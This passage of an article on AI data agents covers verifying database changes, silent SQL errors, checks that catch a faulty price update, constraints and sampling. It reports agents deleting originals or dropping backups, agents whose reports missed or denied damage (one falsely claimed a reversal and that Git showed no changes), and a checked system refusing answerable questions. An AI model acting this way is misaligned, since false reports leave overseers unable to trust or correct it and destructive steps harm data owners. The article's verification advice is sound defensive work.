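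A useful check would compare the copies with something other than the files the agent copied, such as the document sizes that iCloud lists. Opening a few copies before deleting anything would also have revealed the problem. Access controls could also have helped, since Cowork's option to allow changes but not deletions would have preserved the originals even though the copies were useless.

An agent can make the same mistake in a database. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that dropped the backup during a migration before it had finished transferring the data.

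### What agents report after causing damage

An agent that believes its copies are good will probably report success. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, the four main models caused damage in 739 runs, and in 149 of these (20.2%) the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of the 149, the agent wrote no report at all, nearly always because it had reached its 15-turn limit.

Agents wrote a report in the other 616 damaging runs, and at least 26 of these reports (4.2%) missed or denied the change. The scoring program had flagged 49, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. One of the 23 named the dropped table and then said another table was untouched. The researchers didn't check the reports that the program hadn't flagged, so the true number may be higher.

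The rate was much higher in Wang and colleagues' replications, at 57% of harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (77 of 136) and 37% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The scoring may explain part of the gap. Kaya and colleagues' program counted a report as naming the change if it contained the changed object's name, so a vague report such as "tidied up the orders table" could pass even if the agent had deleted real customers' orders.

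Many of these reports may be honest mistakes, since an agent can't describe damage from a hazard it never noticed. But that doesn't excuse the agent in Al Hasan and Biswas' collection that falsely reported reversing a settings change. It also told the developer that Git showed no changes, which a single command would have disproved.

Kaya and colleagues advise companies to compare the database's state before and after an agent acts instead of relying on the agent's report. The comparison should include settings as well as rows. In one of their trials, an agent under pressure to free disk space cut the time that Kafka keeps production audit messages from seven days to four. Kafka deletes the older messages at its next cleanup, so checking only the messages right after the command might have found nothing missing.

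### Queries that run and return wrong answers

*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes an analytics agent that needed the last letter of a product code. It wrote `SUBSTR(product_id, -1)`, which counts back from the end of the text in some versions of SQL. The agent's version doesn't support this and returned an empty string instead of an error, so the query matched no rows and the agent reported "no data found". Earlier tests had missed the bug because their questions were about whole categories or used fixed product codes.

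Several benchmarks measure how often a query runs but returns the wrong result. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, gave a small model 100 questions about realistic databases. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) tested an older model on Oracle's database. In *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), models had to rewrite 180 working queries without changing their results.

| Benchmark | Model | Queries that ran | Ran but gave a wrong result |
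|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and Moharir | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 of 100 | 64 (76%) |
| *ESQ-Bench* | GPT-4o | 94 of 95 | 19 (20%) |
| *SQL-RewriteBench* | DeepSeek-V4 | 171 of 180 | 44 (26%) |
| *SQL-RewriteBench* | GPT-5.5 | 178 of 180 | 7 (4%) |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to give a general error rate. Some supposed agent errors are actually mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found cases in which the agent's query was right but the reference answer contained duplicate rows.

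The best systems do far better than Haiku 4.5. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports a system that matches human accuracy on BIRD, the collection Dutta and Moharir drew their questions from. Of its 64 remaining failures, 44 came from ambiguous questions and 20 from the model. More capable models won't necessarily remove that ambiguity. If a manager asks for "churned users", the agent may count everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days when the company defines churn differently.

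The typical mistake is selecting the wrong rows. *EntSQL* (2026), which tests questions that depend on company documents, classified 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max. The query had the wrong filter in 54.6% of them and the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period, in another 14.4%. Combining tables also causes errors. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an identifier column that appears in two tables but holds account numbers in one and service numbers in the other.

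A query can also return the correct answer by luck. Of Haiku 4.5's 20 correct answers, 11 came from queries that failed Dutta and Moharir's check of whether the query did what the question asked. A query that should exclude trial accounts but doesn't will give the right total only until the first trial account appears. The researchers' check compared each query with a reference, so it may have rejected some legitimate alternatives.

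Counting rows catches few of these errors. Of DeepSeek-V4's 44 wrong results in *SQL-RewriteBench*, 37 had the right number of rows. A better check compares the answer with information from another source. For instance, revenue by region should add up to the total in the accounts, and a query about a product that sold yesterday should not return "no data found".

Checking before answering can make a system refuse questions it could have answered. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) added rule checks to a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with an unchecked 32-billion-parameter model on 80 tasks. On answerable questions, the checked system gave no wrong numbers and the larger model gave four. But the checked system also refused 12 questions it could have answered and asked for needless clarification on 4 more. Its zero-error result leaves out another 21 questions, which it answered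 even though they were ambiguous or had no answer in the data.

### A price rise for Turkey

The same kind of faulty filter can also make writes go wrong. Kaya and colleagues asked agents to raise the totals on orders from Turkish customers by 10%. With the default login, agents lost or wrongly altered protected rows in 12 of 324 trials, although in one of the 12 the agent had only renamed the table.

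Suppose the shop also sells subscriptions. It has 10,000 subscribers paying €20 a month, and 400 of them live in Turkey. A user asks for a 10% price rise in Turkey, and the agent runs this:

```
UPDATE subscriptions SET price = price * 1.10
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM customers
              WHERE country = 'TR');
```

The agent left out a line linking each subscription to its own customer, so the inner query only checks whether any Turkish customer exists. One does, so the condition is true for every subscription. All 10,000 prices rise, and the server reports a successful update.

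| Check | What it finds | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| The account's permissions | The account may update prices | No |
| A denylist rule against updates with no condition | The statement has a condition | No |
| A constraint that prices stay between €5 and €50 | The new price is €22 | No |
| A limit of 1,000 changed rows | 10,000 changed rows | Yes |
| A rule that prices outside Turkey still total €192,000 | A total of €211,200 | Yes |
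| A comparison of each price before and after, by country | 9,600 changed prices outside Turkey | Yes |
| A person's review of ten random changed rows | Almost certainly a subscriber outside Turkey | Yes |

The shop can run the automatic checks inside a transaction and roll back if one finds a problem. Customers may have to wait while the database keeps the rows locked, so for a large change it is better to run the update on a copy first, along with the checks, since the update alone won't reveal errors.

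Whoever writes the checks should not take the expected numbers from the agent's own statement. If the harness counted the rows that match the faulty condition, the expected and actual counts would both be 10,000, so the check would pass. A separate query that counts Turkish subscribers would return 400.

A row limit is the crudest of these checks. It would block a legitimate price rise for everyone and miss a rise applied to 400 German subscribers by mistake. A check on the total outside Turkey would catch the German error. But neither check would detect the agent running the correct statement twice after a timeout, which would raise the Turkish price to €24.20. Only a check on the amounts would catch that error, because Turkish subscriptions would total €9,680 instead of €8,800.

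### Constraints that make errors visible

A database constraint can prevent the second run. The shop could record each rise in a table whose primary key combines the subscriber with an ID for the price change. The database would then reject a second row for the same subscriber and price change. If the shop writes the record and the new price in one transaction, the repeat fails and the price stays at €22.

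*ArrivalBench* (2026) tests data pipelines that agents write, meaning programs that repeatedly load and process new data. A pipeline that is correct on its first run may be wrong on later ones. Claude Sonnet 5 added far more safeguards, mostly primary key constraints, when the prompt included a paragraph about this hazard.

| Claude Sonnet 5's pipelines | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
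| Silent failures | 48.2% | 10.5% |
| Crashes | 9.0% | 37.0% |
| All failures | 51.0% | 44.0% |

The silent rate appears to exclude crashed pipelines, which would explain why the first two rows don't add up to the third. Most of the improvement came from turning silent errors into crashes, not from writing correct programs. This is still useful because someone can notice a crash and investigate before the wrong figures reach a report.

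The results also depended on the model. With the warning, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 1,575 checks, while a small model's pipelines were still silently wrong 35.1% of the time.

### How many rows to inspect

Some errors break no constraint and leave every total intact. If an agent sorts 10,000 customer complaints into categories, for example, somebody has to read a sample to find out whether the categories are right. If a share p of the rows is wrong, a random sample of n rows contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

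| Rows that are wrong | 100 rows inspected | 300 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Sampling therefore works well for common errors and poorly for rare ones. It also depends on the reviewer recognising wrong rows. When 1% of rows are wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding an error if they recognise every wrong row, but a 91% chance if they overlook one in five. The reviewer should judge the rows against the original complaints before reading the agent's reasons for its choices.

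A sample also has to come from the right rows. For the price rise, a sample of only the changed prices would miss any Turkish subscriber the agent had skipped. Kaya and colleagues had a similar problem with their own scoring, which tracked one production row in 50. By that measure, 612 trials of the main comparison had losses. The total was 698 when they also counted other deleted rows and altered tables.

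Companies can test their content checks by planting errors. Before their main experiment, Kaya and colleagues damaged each database in known ways and confirmed that their comparison detected the damage. The shop could do the same in staging by applying the faulty price rise and seeing which checks catch it.

### What permissions can still do

The shop's `prod_reader` role would have prevented the faulty price rise. It would not stop an agent from telling the owner that Turkish subscriptions bring in €200,000 a month, and the owner might then set prices based on that answer.

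When the agent needs to write, a narrower permission can sometimes enforce part of the task. PostgreSQL, for example, can restrict a role to certain rows. If the agent's role had been able to update only Turkish subscriptions, the faulty statement would have changed only the right 400 prices. Somebody would have to write that rule for the task, and it wouldn't stop a price rise from being applied twice.

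Permissions can also preserve the data needed to correct a mistake. If an agent's account can copy data but not delete it, the originals stay in place until somebody has checked the copies. Overwritten values are harder to preserve, because they survive only if the organization has logged them or has a backup from before the error.
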